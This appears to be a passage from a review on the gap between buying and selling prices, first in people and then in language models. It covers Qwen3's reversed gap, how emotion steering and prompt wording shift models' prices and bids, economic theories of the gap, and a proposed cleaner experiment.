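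### Selling a mug for less than it would cost to buy

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked such questions of four open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B). The Qwen and Olmo models have between four and eight billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Most of the analysis covers thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, because their choices more often obeyed basic rules of consistency. One such rule is that a model that chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C.

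The items were small things that a laboratory might hand out, such as a ceramic mug, a spiral notebook, a ballpoint pen, a USB drive, a travel umbrella, a raffle ticket and an insulated lunch bag. Each came with a short neutral description. The mug, for example, was plain white, held 11 ounces and had no logo. To get a selling price, Tak and colleagues told the model that it had just been given the new item and asked, "What is the MINIMUM price you would ACCEPT to sell it?" To get a buying price, they told the model that it did not own the item and asked for "the MAXIMUM price you would PAY to buy it" (capitals in the originals). The model had to answer with a single dollar price, and they averaged the prices over all items after limiting extreme answers.

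Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89, a gap of −$2.72 and a WTA/WTP ratio of 0.66. These averages give a score of −0.34 under Malberg and colleagues' formula, lower than that of any of their 20 models. The other three models also had selling prices below their buying prices. A trader could exploit such a model by selling it a mug and buying the mug back for less.

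The Qwen3 models' λ doesn't explain the reversal. Tak and colleagues offered the models coin tosses with various gains and losses and recorded which ones they accepted. With no induced emotion, λ was about 1, which gives equal prices under the earlier derivation. A ratio of 0.66 would need a λ of 0.66 if paying counts as an ordinary cost, or 0.81 if it counts as a loss.

There is some reason to doubt how well the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, handles valuation. In another test, it chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and it required less extra money to wait when the delay was longer, which makes no sense as a preference. However, Qwen3-8B sensibly required more for longer delays and still had a reversed gap, so confusion in one very small model does not fully explain the reversal.

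Both teams tested Llama 3.1 and got different results. Tak and colleagues found a reversed gap in it, while Malberg and colleagues found one only in the 70-billion-parameter version. The teams used different items, answer scales and roles, any of which could explain the difference.

### Induced emotions and other reasons for selling

Tak and colleagues tested whether emotions shift a model's prices as they shift people's. They note that in people, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, often by enough to reverse the usual gap, while disgust lowers both. They induced each emotion in two ways. One was to write it into the prompt, with a persona or a short scene. The other was steering, which adds a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations while it produces its answer.

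They also tried two other selling prompts to test one possible cause of the reversal. A model might lower its price because a request for a selling price suggests that the owner wants to get rid of the item. The "unload" prompt made this explicit by telling the model that it had bought the new item but now wanted to get rid of it. In the "gift-buyer" prompt, the model had received the item as an unexpected gift and somebody else was asking to buy it. All the prices in the table are averages for Qwen3-4B.

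| Induced emotion | Selling price | Buying price | WTA/WTP | Selling price, "unload" | Selling price, "gift-buyer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.17 | $7.89 | 0.66 | $3.84 | $4.13 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | 0.60 | $3.75 | $4.59 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | 0.66 | $2.53 | $3.97 |
| Sadness, by steering | $5.21 | $9.95 | 0.52 | $5.23 | $3.97 |
| Disgust, by steering | $4.12 | $10.14 | 0.41 | $3.28 | $3.48 |

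The gap stayed reversed in every condition. Of the four emotional conditions, only disgust in the prompt matched the human pattern, lowering both prices. Inducing disgust by steering raised the buying price by more than a quarter, whereas disgust lowers it in people. Sadness lowers people's selling prices and raises their buying prices, but in the model, prompting produced only the first effect and steering only the second. Tak and colleagues treat these shifts as secondary because the model didn't show the human gap even without an emotion.

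They conclude that an urge to unload the item doesn't fully explain the reversal, because both alternative selling prices stayed below the buying price. Their figures support the stronger conclusion that Qwen3-4B's selling price was below its buying price even though the model apparently hadn't read the original question as one about getting rid of something. If it had, saying so explicitly should have changed the selling price little, but the price fell by a quarter, from $5.17 to $3.84.

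The gift-buyer prompt is harder to interpret. Tak and colleagues report that it produced higher prices than the unload prompt across conditions, but when steering induced sadness, its price was lower ($3.97 against $5.23). With no induced emotion, the difference was only 29 cents, and they report no measure of spread for the averages. The gift-buyer price was also a fifth below the original selling price, even though the original prompt also described an item the model had just been given.

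### Helpfulness as a cause

Tak and colleagues suggest post-training as one possible cause, though they did not test this. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it to be a helpful assistant. This training might make the model default to what is fair to everybody, and so set a lower selling price than a self-interested owner would.

This view combines two ideas with different predictions. If a model quotes a fair price, it should quote the same one to a buyer and a seller, and the gap should be zero. That would fit the average in Malberg and colleagues' study quite well. For the gap to reverse, the model has to favour the other party by selling for less than the fair price, offering to pay more than it, or both.

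Neither idea fits all of Qwen3-4B's answers. The shop price of a new mug doesn't depend on why its owner is selling or whether the buyer feels disgust, yet the model's prices changed with both. A model that starts from a fair price and adjusts it could still produce the unload result, since an owner may reasonably accept less when she wants to be rid of something. The steering results are harder to explain this way, although adding patterns to a model's activations may change its answers in ways unrelated to how it normally sets a price.

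Generosity may lower the selling price, but the evidence is thin. The gift-buyer prompt gives the model a particular person to be generous to, and with no induced emotion the selling price fell by about a dollar. But when sadness or disgust was written into the prompt, the price was higher than with the original wording.

Auctions provide some evidence against generosity in buyers. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), agents from four model families bid in sealed auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. The agents bid too low by 2.67 on average, and by 3.40 when the prompt described payment as a deduction from the agent's endowment. A buyer who wanted to be generous to the seller would be unlikely to underbid. But the agents may have been copying the habits of ordinary auctions, where winners pay their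 own bids and should bid less than the item is worth to them. Agents in an auction are also told to compete, unlike agents who are simply asked about a mug.

Researchers could test the helpfulness explanation directly by asking the same model both questions before and after post-training. If the reversal appeared only afterwards, that would strongly support the explanation. Tak and colleagues propose training models to reason about what a thing is worth to one particular party, or adding worked examples of buying, selling and bargaining to prompts. Either change would help a model that bargains on someone's behalf, but a user who asks what to charge for an old bicycle probably wants the fair price.

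### Market prices in the human gap

The reference-price account, one explanation of the human gap, also involves market prices. It holds that owners and non-owners may like an item equally well and agree about what it costs, but use the market price differently. Sellers ask for something near that price because they don't want to sell the item for less than it would fetch. Most buyers don't want the item very much and will only buy it at a price low enough to be a good deal.

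Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick tested this in 2012 by showing people a candy with a price tag of either $4.00 or $1.49 and asking them for a buying or selling price. Achtypi and colleagues describe this work.

| Price tag | Mean selling price | Mean buying price | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 | 1.87 |
| $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 | 1.32 |

The higher tag raised selling prices by about 80% and buying prices by much less, so most of the extra gap came from higher selling prices. If ownership alone made people value the candy more, the tag should have affected the two prices more evenly.

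Achtypi and colleagues then found 13 studies, three of them by Weaver and Frederick, in which people had seen the shop price before they named their own. In all 13, selling prices were closer to the shop price than buying prices were, and both were usually below it. For a metro ticket that cost €2.20, owners wanted €1.79 on average and buyers offered €1.33.

Sellers also tended to ask for about what they believed an item cost in shops, while buyers offered less. In a second experiment with the university water bottle, Achtypi and colleagues found that the median buyer and the median seller both put its market price at £5.00, but the seller wanted £4.80 and the buyer offered £2.50. In a third experiment, 83 people estimated the shop prices of ten household goods, such as tongs and a rolling pin, and learned at least a week later whether they would be buyers or sellers. Sellers' prices were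 close to their own earlier estimates for most of the goods, while buyers' prices were clearly lower for nearly all of them. Buyers could also tick a box to say they didn't want an item at any price, and the median buyer wanted only one of the ten.

Achtypi and colleagues call this a description of how prices correspond to beliefs and don't claim to have ruled out loss aversion. Weaver and Frederick's price-tag experiment is stronger evidence of cause because they changed the reference price themselves.

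A simplified version of the account predicts a model's gap from the market price, r, and what the item is worth to the person, v. A seller asks for about r. A buyer offers v, but never more than r, because the shop charges only r. The gap is then r − v when v is below r, and zero otherwise. For the water bottle, r is £5.00 and v might be £2.50, which gives a gap of £2.50.

The gap predicted by the reference-price account can shrink to zero but can't become negative. It would be zero for a model that has no personal value v for the good and uses the reference price r for both buying and selling, which is the simple fair-price view. Strictly speaking, a model has no use for a bottle, so its v is zero and it should refuse to pay anything. Qwen3-4B offered nearly $8 on average for goods of this sort, so it was evidently not reporting what they were worth to it. The reference-price account can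 therefore explain why a model would show no gap, but a reversed gap needs a further cause.

### What could push the selling price below the buying price

The wording of the prompts may explain the reversal. A model might start from a price of about $6.50, lower it when asked for a "MINIMUM" and raise it when asked for a "MAXIMUM". An adjustment of about $1.36 each way would produce the observed $5.17 and $7.89, but this fit is not evidence for the explanation, since one can always choose two numbers to match two averages. A researcher could test the explanation by asking for the minimum and maximum price at which such mugs sell, without mentioning ownership. If the answers are again about $5 and $8, the reversal doesn't depend on ownership. Malberg and colleagues also asked for a minimum and a maximum and found only a slight reversal on average, so these words don't produce a large reversal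 in every model.

Another possible explanation is that buyers and sellers face different fair prices. Someone who buys a new mug usually pays the shop price, whereas someone who sells one privately usually gets less, even if the mug is unused. A model that knew this and answered both questions accurately would give a lower price for selling than for buying, without being generous or misreading the question. A ratio of 0.66 seems plausible for such a discount. Tak and colleagues did not ask the models what each item costs in a shop or what it would sell for second-hand, and those two figures would help considerably to test this explanation.

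Marks and Vollberg found that gains weigh more than losses in models' reported feelings. This amounts to a λ below 1, which would also reverse the gap. They suggest the imbalance comes from post-training, which may favour agreeable, positive language, or from human writing, where positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. But Tak and colleagues' Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 when they chose between gambles, so the imbalance could explain a reversed gap only if stating a price is more like reporting a feeling than making a choice.

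Each of these explanations suggests a change to the prompt that should make the reversal disappear or shrink.

| Explanation | Why the selling price is lower | Change that should remove the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | The model favours the other party | Tell it to consider only its own interest |
| Shading | It lowers a "minimum" and raises a "maximum" | Ask yes-or-no questions at fixed prices |
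| Resale discount | Private sellers get less than shops | Guarantee a full refund at the shop |
| Tilt towards gains | The money gained outweighs the mug lost | Ask for both prices in one prompt |

The last change is based on Marks and Vollberg's finding that two of their models gave ratings nearly proportional to the money when they rated all outcomes together. Shading and the resale discount seem more likely than the others because they require only ordinary knowledge of words and prices, but nobody seems to have run these comparisons.

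### Models of 2026

The models in the two direct studies were old or small. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have collected both a buying price and a selling price for the same good from that year's leading models. Related work covers only one of the two prices at a time.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses models' choices between options to estimate what they would pay for particular features. The estimates differed widely between models and changed a good deal when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. The paper gives no selling prices to compare them with.

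*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong forum post, reports results from 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but, in a separate session, set a higher selling price on the riskier one. If the two gambles have the same average payoff, a model that quoted fair prices would price them equally, so the fair-price view may not hold for the selling prices of newer models either.

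Weaver and Frederick's candy experiment would be easy to repeat on these models. Both the buying and selling prices should follow the price tag if a model quotes fair prices, but the selling price should follow it much more closely than the buying price if the model imitates people.

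## The view that the wording of the question makes the gap

The two teams that tested Llama 3.1 used different items, answer scales and roles, and they found different gaps. On the wording view, details like these produce the gap, and the respondent has no stable difference between what it would pay and what it would accept. If so, a researcher should be able to enlarge, remove or reverse the gap by changing the procedure without changing the item. Economists have argued since 2005 about whether this is true of people.

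### The dispute over mugs and lotteries

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, suspected that the gap for mugs came from participants who misunderstood how to state a price. They combined safeguards that other experimenters had already devised: a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, training in how it works, anonymous answers and paid practice. For practice, participants priced 14 lotteries before the mug. Four paid a small sum for certain, two were small gambles and eight were larger gambles.

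Plott and Zeiler found the usual gap when they repeated Kahneman and colleagues' older procedure. But with all the safeguards in place, selling prices were not significantly higher than buying prices. They concluded that the gap can be "turned on and off" without changing the mug, so it is poor evidence that owning a mug makes people value it more.

However, the safeguards may have changed more than participants' understanding. Buyers only inspected a neighbour's mug in the older procedure, but in the new one they also had a mug in their hands when they named a price. A commenter on *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, a forum post about the experiment, objected that this alone could remove the gap, because buyers and sellers would be about equally attached to their mugs. The commenter also noted that one of the three experiments left out the paid practice and had broadly similar results, so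 the practice probably wasn't what removed the gap.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's participants had also named buying and selling prices for the practice lotteries, and that these prices showed a significant and persistent gap. The 2005 paper had not reported them in detail. Isoni and colleagues ran new experiments and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. If misunderstanding of the procedure were the whole explanation, the same procedure should have removed both gaps.

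Plott and Zeiler replied in a working paper, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), which they circulated before the criticism appeared in print. They wrote that they had used the lotteries only as training, so participants had received no training before the lotteries. They also wrote that many participants had stated irrational values for the lotteries. Buyers and sellers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the lotteries would turn out, so the two groups may not have been pricing quite the same thing.

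This reply explains the lottery gap but makes the theory hard to refute, because any gap that survives the safeguards can be attributed to a misunderstanding they failed to prevent. Plott and Zeiler themselves say they have no general theory of what counts as a misconception. The mug result is also less secure than it first looked. Isoni and colleagues reproduced it, but Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, could not. The lottery gap also appeared in the surveys by Chapman and colleagues. The procedure clearly affects the human gap, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of it.

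### Habits of buying low and selling high

People may understand the procedure and still haggle out of habit. In *The Endowment Effect*, Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020) tested this explanation against loss aversion by adding a third question, in which owners had to pay to keep what they had.

Sellers were told that a pen was theirs, used it for a boring task and then named the price they would sell it for. A pay-to-keep group was also told that the pen was theirs and used it, but then learned that they would lose it unless they paid. Buyers did the task with a pencil while the pen was nearby, and then said what they would pay for the pen.

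Loss aversion predicts that an owner would pay λ times as much to keep an item as a buyer would pay to get it, whether paying counts as a cost or a loss. For an item worth $5 and a λ of 2, the earlier derivation has a buyer offering $5 if paying counts as a cost and $2.50 if it counts as a loss. By the same reasoning, an owner would pay up to $10 in the first case and $5 in the second to keep the item.

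The two prices were similar on average, and both were far below the selling price. This implies a λ of about 1 for the pen, so the act of selling raised the price. A loss-aversion theorist could answer that people stop thinking of the pen as theirs once they learn that they must pay for it, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. But the comparison is useful for models because it changes whether the respondent sells or pays without changing the statement of ownership.

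### Reworded auctions and school choices

*Engineering Simplicity* tested several wordings of this kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers chose these models from 2024 and early 2025 because they still made enough mistakes for a change of wording to matter.

In the auctions, three agents each had a random value for the item between $0 and $49, and each agent's best strategy was to bid exactly that value. The researchers measured mistakes by the signed error, which is the bid minus the value, and the absolute error, which ignores the sign. A bid of $17 on a value of $20 has a signed error of −$3 and an absolute error of $3. Ignoring the sign prevents overbids from cancelling underbids in the average.

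The auction's rules and the agents' values were the same under every wording. The gain wording described every outcome as a gain from zero. The loss wording gave the agent an initial sum and described outcomes as losses from it. The endowment wording described the payment as a deduction from the agent's endowment. The WTA/WTP wording asked the agent to compare a selling price with a buying price.

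| Wording | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Endowment | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| WTA/WTP | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

The loss and endowment wordings made bids worse on average, while the WTA/WTP wording made them slightly better. The effects differed between models, and none of the changes in absolute error was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

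A school-matching task gave a different ordering. Four agents played students, each with a preference ranking of four schools, and submitted rankings to a procedure under which submitting the true ranking is always best. The error was the share of the six pairs of schools that an agent put in the wrong order. It rose from 4.2% with the standard description, or about one misplaced pair in every four rankings, to about 12.6% with the WTA/WTP wording, or about three in every four.

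The models' school rankings were least accurate under the same wording that went with their most accurate bids. Nobody buys or sells anything in the matching task, so ownership can't explain why mentioning buying and selling prices tripled the error. The wording may have distracted the models or suggested that the task called for strategy. A gap that appears when a prompt mentions owning and selling could have a similar cause.

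*Engineering Simplicity* also has some evidence of a buying habit like the one Smitizsky and colleagues propose. Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding, and the most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but not when they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o stated this intention in 66% of its plans when winners paid their own bid and in 68% when they paid the second-highest. On average, it bid between 82% and 88% of the value in both cases.

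Explaining the rules worked somewhat like Plott and Zeiler's training. When the prompt added that a bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays, the mean absolute error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one lowered it to $1.29. The agents' plans hardly mentioned the added explanation, even as their bids improved. A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it has understood a valuation procedure.

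Wording can affect newer models too. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes under the standard rules. The researchers then restated the same payment rule, telling each agent that its "price to win" was the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfect bids to a mean absolute error of $8.70, mostly because it derived the best strategy for the wrong kind of auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

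### Wording and purchases by models of 2026

Ordinary purchases, unlike auctions, usually have no correct answer. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. A sentence before each question presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter, while the products and prices stayed the same.

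Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat instead of an ordinary purchase, and the share of premium choices rose by 248% on average. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the share by 36%. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to these changes in wording, and letting a model reason first sometimes made it more sensitive.

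Sun and colleagues' result bears on how researchers ask for selling prices, although their own study didn't ask for them. Researchers typically tell a model that it has just received the item when they ask for a selling price, but don't mention a gift when they ask for a buying price. If a gift card can change what a model buys, telling a model that it was given a mug may change the price it asks for the mug, whether or not ownership matters.

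### When "it depends" is not an allowed answer

Asking for a single dollar price assumes that the respondent has one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models can decline to take a side. They compared the stated values of 24 models with the values implied by the models' choices. The models included members of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Claude families.

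For the stated ranking, each model compared pairs drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. For the revealed ranking, it chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues worked out which values its choices favoured. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The model had to pick a side in some versions, but in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

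| Stated values | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick | Must pick | Varied widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick | Clearly higher; from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Agreement probably rose in the middle row because forced answers include many near coin-flips, which add noise to the stated ranking. Dropping them leaves the comparisons where the model has a firm view. Agreement fell in the last row mostly because some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that these models act against their stated values.

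In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. If models have so few firm preferences about privacy and truthfulness, they may have none about what a notebook is worth. A model asked for a price will still give one, but the number must then come from something else, such as a remembered shop price or the word "minimum" in the prompt. This is perhaps the best argument for the wording view, although Mahajan and colleagues asked about values such as privacy, not prices.

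### How noise can make two procedures disagree

Two procedures can also give different results when the wording has no effect on preferences. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* for people who either choose between two gambles or state a value for each.

Suppose someone can have $14 for certain or a coin toss that pays $30 or nothing. The toss is worth $13 to her, so she prefers the $14. If she rarely makes mistakes when choosing, she might take the $14 nine times out of ten. Stating an exact value is harder, so her stated value for the toss might fall below $14 only six times out of ten. A researcher might conclude from this difference that choosing makes her more cautious, even though her preference is the same in both tasks.

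O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments in which choices and valuations seemed to conflict. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the results were statistically distinguishable from what stable preferences would produce. But noise doesn't explain everything, because they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments when they used data on the same individuals' choices and valuations and made further assumptions about the shape of the noise. People were more cautious when choosing in roughly half of the groups, and more cautious when valuing in the other half.

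Noise of this kind can weaken a preference in the data but can't reverse it for a single respondent. If she prefers the $14, more than half of her choices and more than half of her valuations should favour it. The theory is therefore easier to test on a model than on a group of people, since a researcher can ask one model the same question hundreds of times. The forum post on Claude Opus 4.7 and other models reported that the models chose safer gambles but set higher selling prices for riskier ones. If one model did both in more than half of its runs on the same pair of gambles, this kind of noise could not be the cause.

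Noise can create a gap between buying and selling prices too, if one question is noisier than the other. Suppose a model values a mug at $6 and answers on a scale from $0 to $20, but sometimes picks a number at random. Random answers average $10. If 10% of its buying prices and 40% of its selling prices are random, the averages are $6.40 and $7.60, a gap of $1.20 with no difference in value. The median is $6 for both questions. Selling questions could plausibly be noisier if the model has seen fewer examples of people selling mugs than buying them.

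### Problems that arise only with models

A model may recognise the experiment, since a prompt that gives it a mug and asks for the lowest price it would accept closely resembles the Cornell study. It could then reproduce the textbook gap, or name equal prices to avoid a well-known bias. Neither answer would show how it prices things when it doesn't recognise the experiment.

Shop prices influence people's answers too, but experimenters can choose an item whose price their participants don't know. A model has probably seen prices for nearly every common item, along with second-hand listings, and the words "buy" and "sell" may lead it to draw on different prices.

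The marketing researchers George Gui and Olivier Toubia pointed out that when an experimenter changes only the price in a prompt, the model may also change its assumptions about the item. For example, it may assume that a $12 jar of jam is better than a $3 jar. If the assumed quality rises with the price, the model's answers no longer show what it would pay for one particular jar.

A statement of ownership can mislead in the same way. "You own this mug" may suggest a used mug, and "someone wants to buy it" may suggest a desirable one, while a buying prompt suggests a new mug in a shop, so the model would be pricing different mugs when buying and selling. A change in the imagined item could also have contributed to the lower selling prices under Tak and colleagues' "unload" prompt.

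### A clean test

An experiment could deal with most of these problems at once. It would run as follows:

1. Invent about 20 small goods that have no known price and don't resemble those in famous experiments. Describe each one's use and condition in identical words in every prompt, and state that it can't be resold.
2. Give the model the same budget each time, such as $50, and specify that it is deciding for itself and not advising anyone.
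3. Assign each conversation one of four roles. A buyer can pay to get the item, a seller can give it up for money, a chooser can take either the item or the money, and a keeper must pay or lose an item it already has.
4. Offer a single price and ask for a yes or a no, which avoids the words "minimum" and "maximum". Explain that a computer drew the price at random, so that it says nothing about quality.
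5. Write about ten versions of each prompt, some of which replace "buy" and "sell" with neutral words such as "exchange".
6. Start a new conversation for every question, repeat each one about 20 times, and take as the model's valuation the price at which half of its answers switch.
7. Repeat part of the experiment with "no preference" as an allowed answer, part with a shop price in the description, and part with tokens that have a fixed cash value.

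With eight prices, the main experiment needs 20 × 4 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 128,000 short conversations per model, slightly fewer than the 140,000 questions in Sun and colleagues' benchmark. The ten versions matter more than the 20 repeats, because repeating one prompt measures only the effect of that prompt. Extra repeats may also add little information, since about 40% of the plans for sealed bids in *Engineering Simplicity* were exact duplicates of others from the same model in the same situation.

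A researcher should check that the fourth step has worked by showing the model an offer of $2 in one conversation and $12 in another, and asking each time how good the item is. If the model rates the item higher at $12, it is still inferring quality from the price.

The four roles and the variations in wording should separate the main explanations:

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Sellers ask more than choosers, and keepers pay more than buyers, in nearly every version | Loss aversion for things owned |
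| Sellers ask more than choosers, keepers pay no more than buyers, and neutral words remove the gap | Habits of buying low and selling high |
| All four valuations move close to the shop price when the prompt gives one | Fair-price answers |
| The gap varies as much between versions of one prompt as between roles, or changes sign | Wording |
| Tokens with a fixed cash value also show a gap | Misunderstanding of the procedure |

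The second result would also fit the modest version of the inheritance view, since a model that imitates people would imitate how they bargain. The researcher could check this by also asking the model to predict what a typical person would do in each role. If those predictions show a gap and the model's own answers don't, the model can predict the human pattern but doesn't reproduce it.

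## The view that a gap can be reasonable

A model is not necessarily making a mistake if its selling price stays above its buying price however a researcher words the question. A person's wealth limits what she can pay for a good but not what she can ask for it. For some goods, even a person with consistent preferences and no loss aversion would name very different buying and selling prices.

### Three consistent respondents

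The size of such a gap depends on how well money can make up for the good. For example, a person with $100 might value both money and the air quality where she lives. As a buyer, she starts with quality 1 and can pay to raise it to 2, while as an owner she starts with quality 2 and can accept money to go back to 1.

Suppose a person has $100 and her satisfaction equals money × air quality, where quality is 1 for the worse air and 2 for the better air. As a buyer, she starts with the worse air and a satisfaction of 100 × 1 = 100. With the better air, she would need only $50 to be equally satisfied, since 50 × 2 = 100, so she would pay up to $50. As an owner, she starts with the better air and a satisfaction of 100 × 2 = 200. With the worse air, she would need $200 to be equally satisfied, so her minimum selling price is $100.

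If a person's satisfaction equals money + 10 × quality, a one-unit improvement in quality is worth $10 to her however much money she has, so her willingness to pay and her willingness to accept are both $10.

Money and quality can also be perfect complements, like left and right shoes. Suppose her satisfaction equals the smaller of her money and 50 × quality. As a buyer, she starts with a satisfaction of 50, limited by the poor air, and would pay up to $50 for the improvement. As an owner, she starts with a satisfaction of 100. Without the better air, her satisfaction can never exceed 50, so no payment would compensate her for losing it.

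| Satisfaction | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| money + 10 × quality | $10 | $10 | 1 |
| money × quality | $50 | $100 | 2 |
| the smaller of money and 50 × quality | $50 | no sum is enough | infinite |

All three respondents weigh gains and losses alike. In the third case, declining to name a selling price is the accurate answer.

### Small changes and irreplaceable goods

For a long time economists expected the gap to be negligible. *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1993) summarises Willig's 1976 argument as implying that the gap is probably less than 5% under most circumstances. Willig was concerned with price changes that have little effect on a person's income. The gap is also small in the money × quality example when the change in quality is small. If quality rises from 1 to 1.05, the buying price is $4.76 and the selling price is $5.00.

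Economists then assumed that the result also held for environmental goods, so their surveys asked people only what they would pay for clean air. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. A shopper who faces a new price can rearrange her purchases, but a resident can't buy a little more clean air to replace what a power plant has spoiled. When the amount of the good changes and people can't adjust it themselves, the gap depends on two quantities:

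- the income elasticity of demand, or how fast demand for the good grows with income
- the elasticity of substitution, or how easily other things can take the good's place

The gap grows with the good's income elasticity divided by its elasticity of substitution. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994) explain in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the gap can be anything from zero to infinity. In the table, the elasticity of substitution is infinite in the first row, 1 in the second and zero in the third.

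Shogren and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on a good having close substitutes, using auctions with 142 students at Iowa State University. Buyers had a small piece of candy and bid to exchange it for a full-size candy bar. Sellers had the bar and named the payment they would accept to trade it for the small piece. In the first round sellers asked for 51 cents on average and buyers offered 40. By the fifth round the averages were 37 and 39 cents, close to the difference in shop prices of about 40 cents. For food with a lower risk of infection, which had no close substitute, the gap persisted through 20 rounds.

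The result supports Hanemann, but substitutes can't be the whole explanation. Shops sold candy bars during the first round too, and there was still a gap. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) supports the same conclusion, since a substitute narrowed the gap there without closing it.

### Why this does not explain the mugs

The argument that buying and selling prices should be nearly equal in the mug experiments relied on the rule that a person's selling price equals what she would pay if she were richer by that selling price. The rule also holds for irreplaceable goods. In the money × quality example, someone with $100 would give up the improvement for $100, and someone with $200 would pay $100 for it.

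Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, used this rule, which they credit to Robert Sugden, to check whether consistent preferences could produce the gaps that people show. If a person becomes richer by WTA, her buying price must rise from WTP to WTA. The share of the extra money that goes into the higher buying price is therefore

share = (WTA − WTP) / WTA = 1 − WTP/WTA

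For a mug with a ratio of 3, the share is two thirds, so someone who won $100 in a lottery would be willing to spend about $67 of it on mugs, which is absurd. The average ratios in their collection of studies imply a share of 66% for ordinary private goods and about 90% for public goods and for health and safety. These shares can't all be right, because the shares of an extra dollar spent on different goods can't add up to more than 100%.

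In direct measurements, buying prices rise with income far less than the ratio of selling to buying price implies. In one study of a public good, the buying price rose by about 0.3 cents for each extra dollar of income, while the study's ratios implied a rise of at least 59 cents. Horowitz and McConnell conclude that the human gap is too large for standard preferences to explain, even when a good has few substitutes.

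The economist John List thinks researchers have dismissed the standard theory too quickly. He examined more than 350 decisions in a working marketplace and found that highly experienced traders behaved largely as the theory predicts. Any gap that remained among them was small enough for the theory to explain. The two positions are compatible if the theory describes experienced traders better than it describes students who have just received a mug.

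The same formula rules out the theory as an explanation for most reversed gaps. In Tak and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17. To be consistent, the model would have to lower its average buying price by $2.72 if its budget rose by that amount. That would make sense for a good that people want less as they get richer, such as the cheapest brand of noodles, but hardly for a whole set of mugs, notebooks and umbrellas.

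### Trades that are hard to undo

A respondent may also be unsure what a thing is worth. In *Willingness-to-Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment*, Zhao and Kling (2000) describe an art lover considering a painting. A friend who deals in art can inspect it in two weeks. If she buys today, she gives up the chance to hear the friend's opinion first, so she will buy today only at a lower price. An owner who sells today gives up the same chance, so the owner will want a higher price.

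Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the painting is equally likely to be worth nothing or $600 to her, and the friend will know which. The price will be the same in two weeks, nobody can reverse the trade, and she values a benefit in two weeks at 80% of the same benefit today.

- If she buys now at price p, she gains $300 − p on average. If she waits, she buys only if the painting turns out to be worth $600, so the average gain is 0.8 × ½ × (600 − p). The two are equal at p = $100, which is her buying price.
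- If she owns the painting and sells now at price r, she gains r − $300 on average. If she waits, she sells only if it turns out to be worthless, so the average gain is 0.8 × ½ × r. The two are equal at r = $500, which is her selling price.

Her selling price is five times her buying price. Her satisfaction is her money plus the painting's value, so neither a limited budget nor a lack of substitutes causes the gap. Zhao and Kling call the $200 difference between each price and the painting's average value of $300 a commitment cost. If she could not delay her decision, both prices would be $300.

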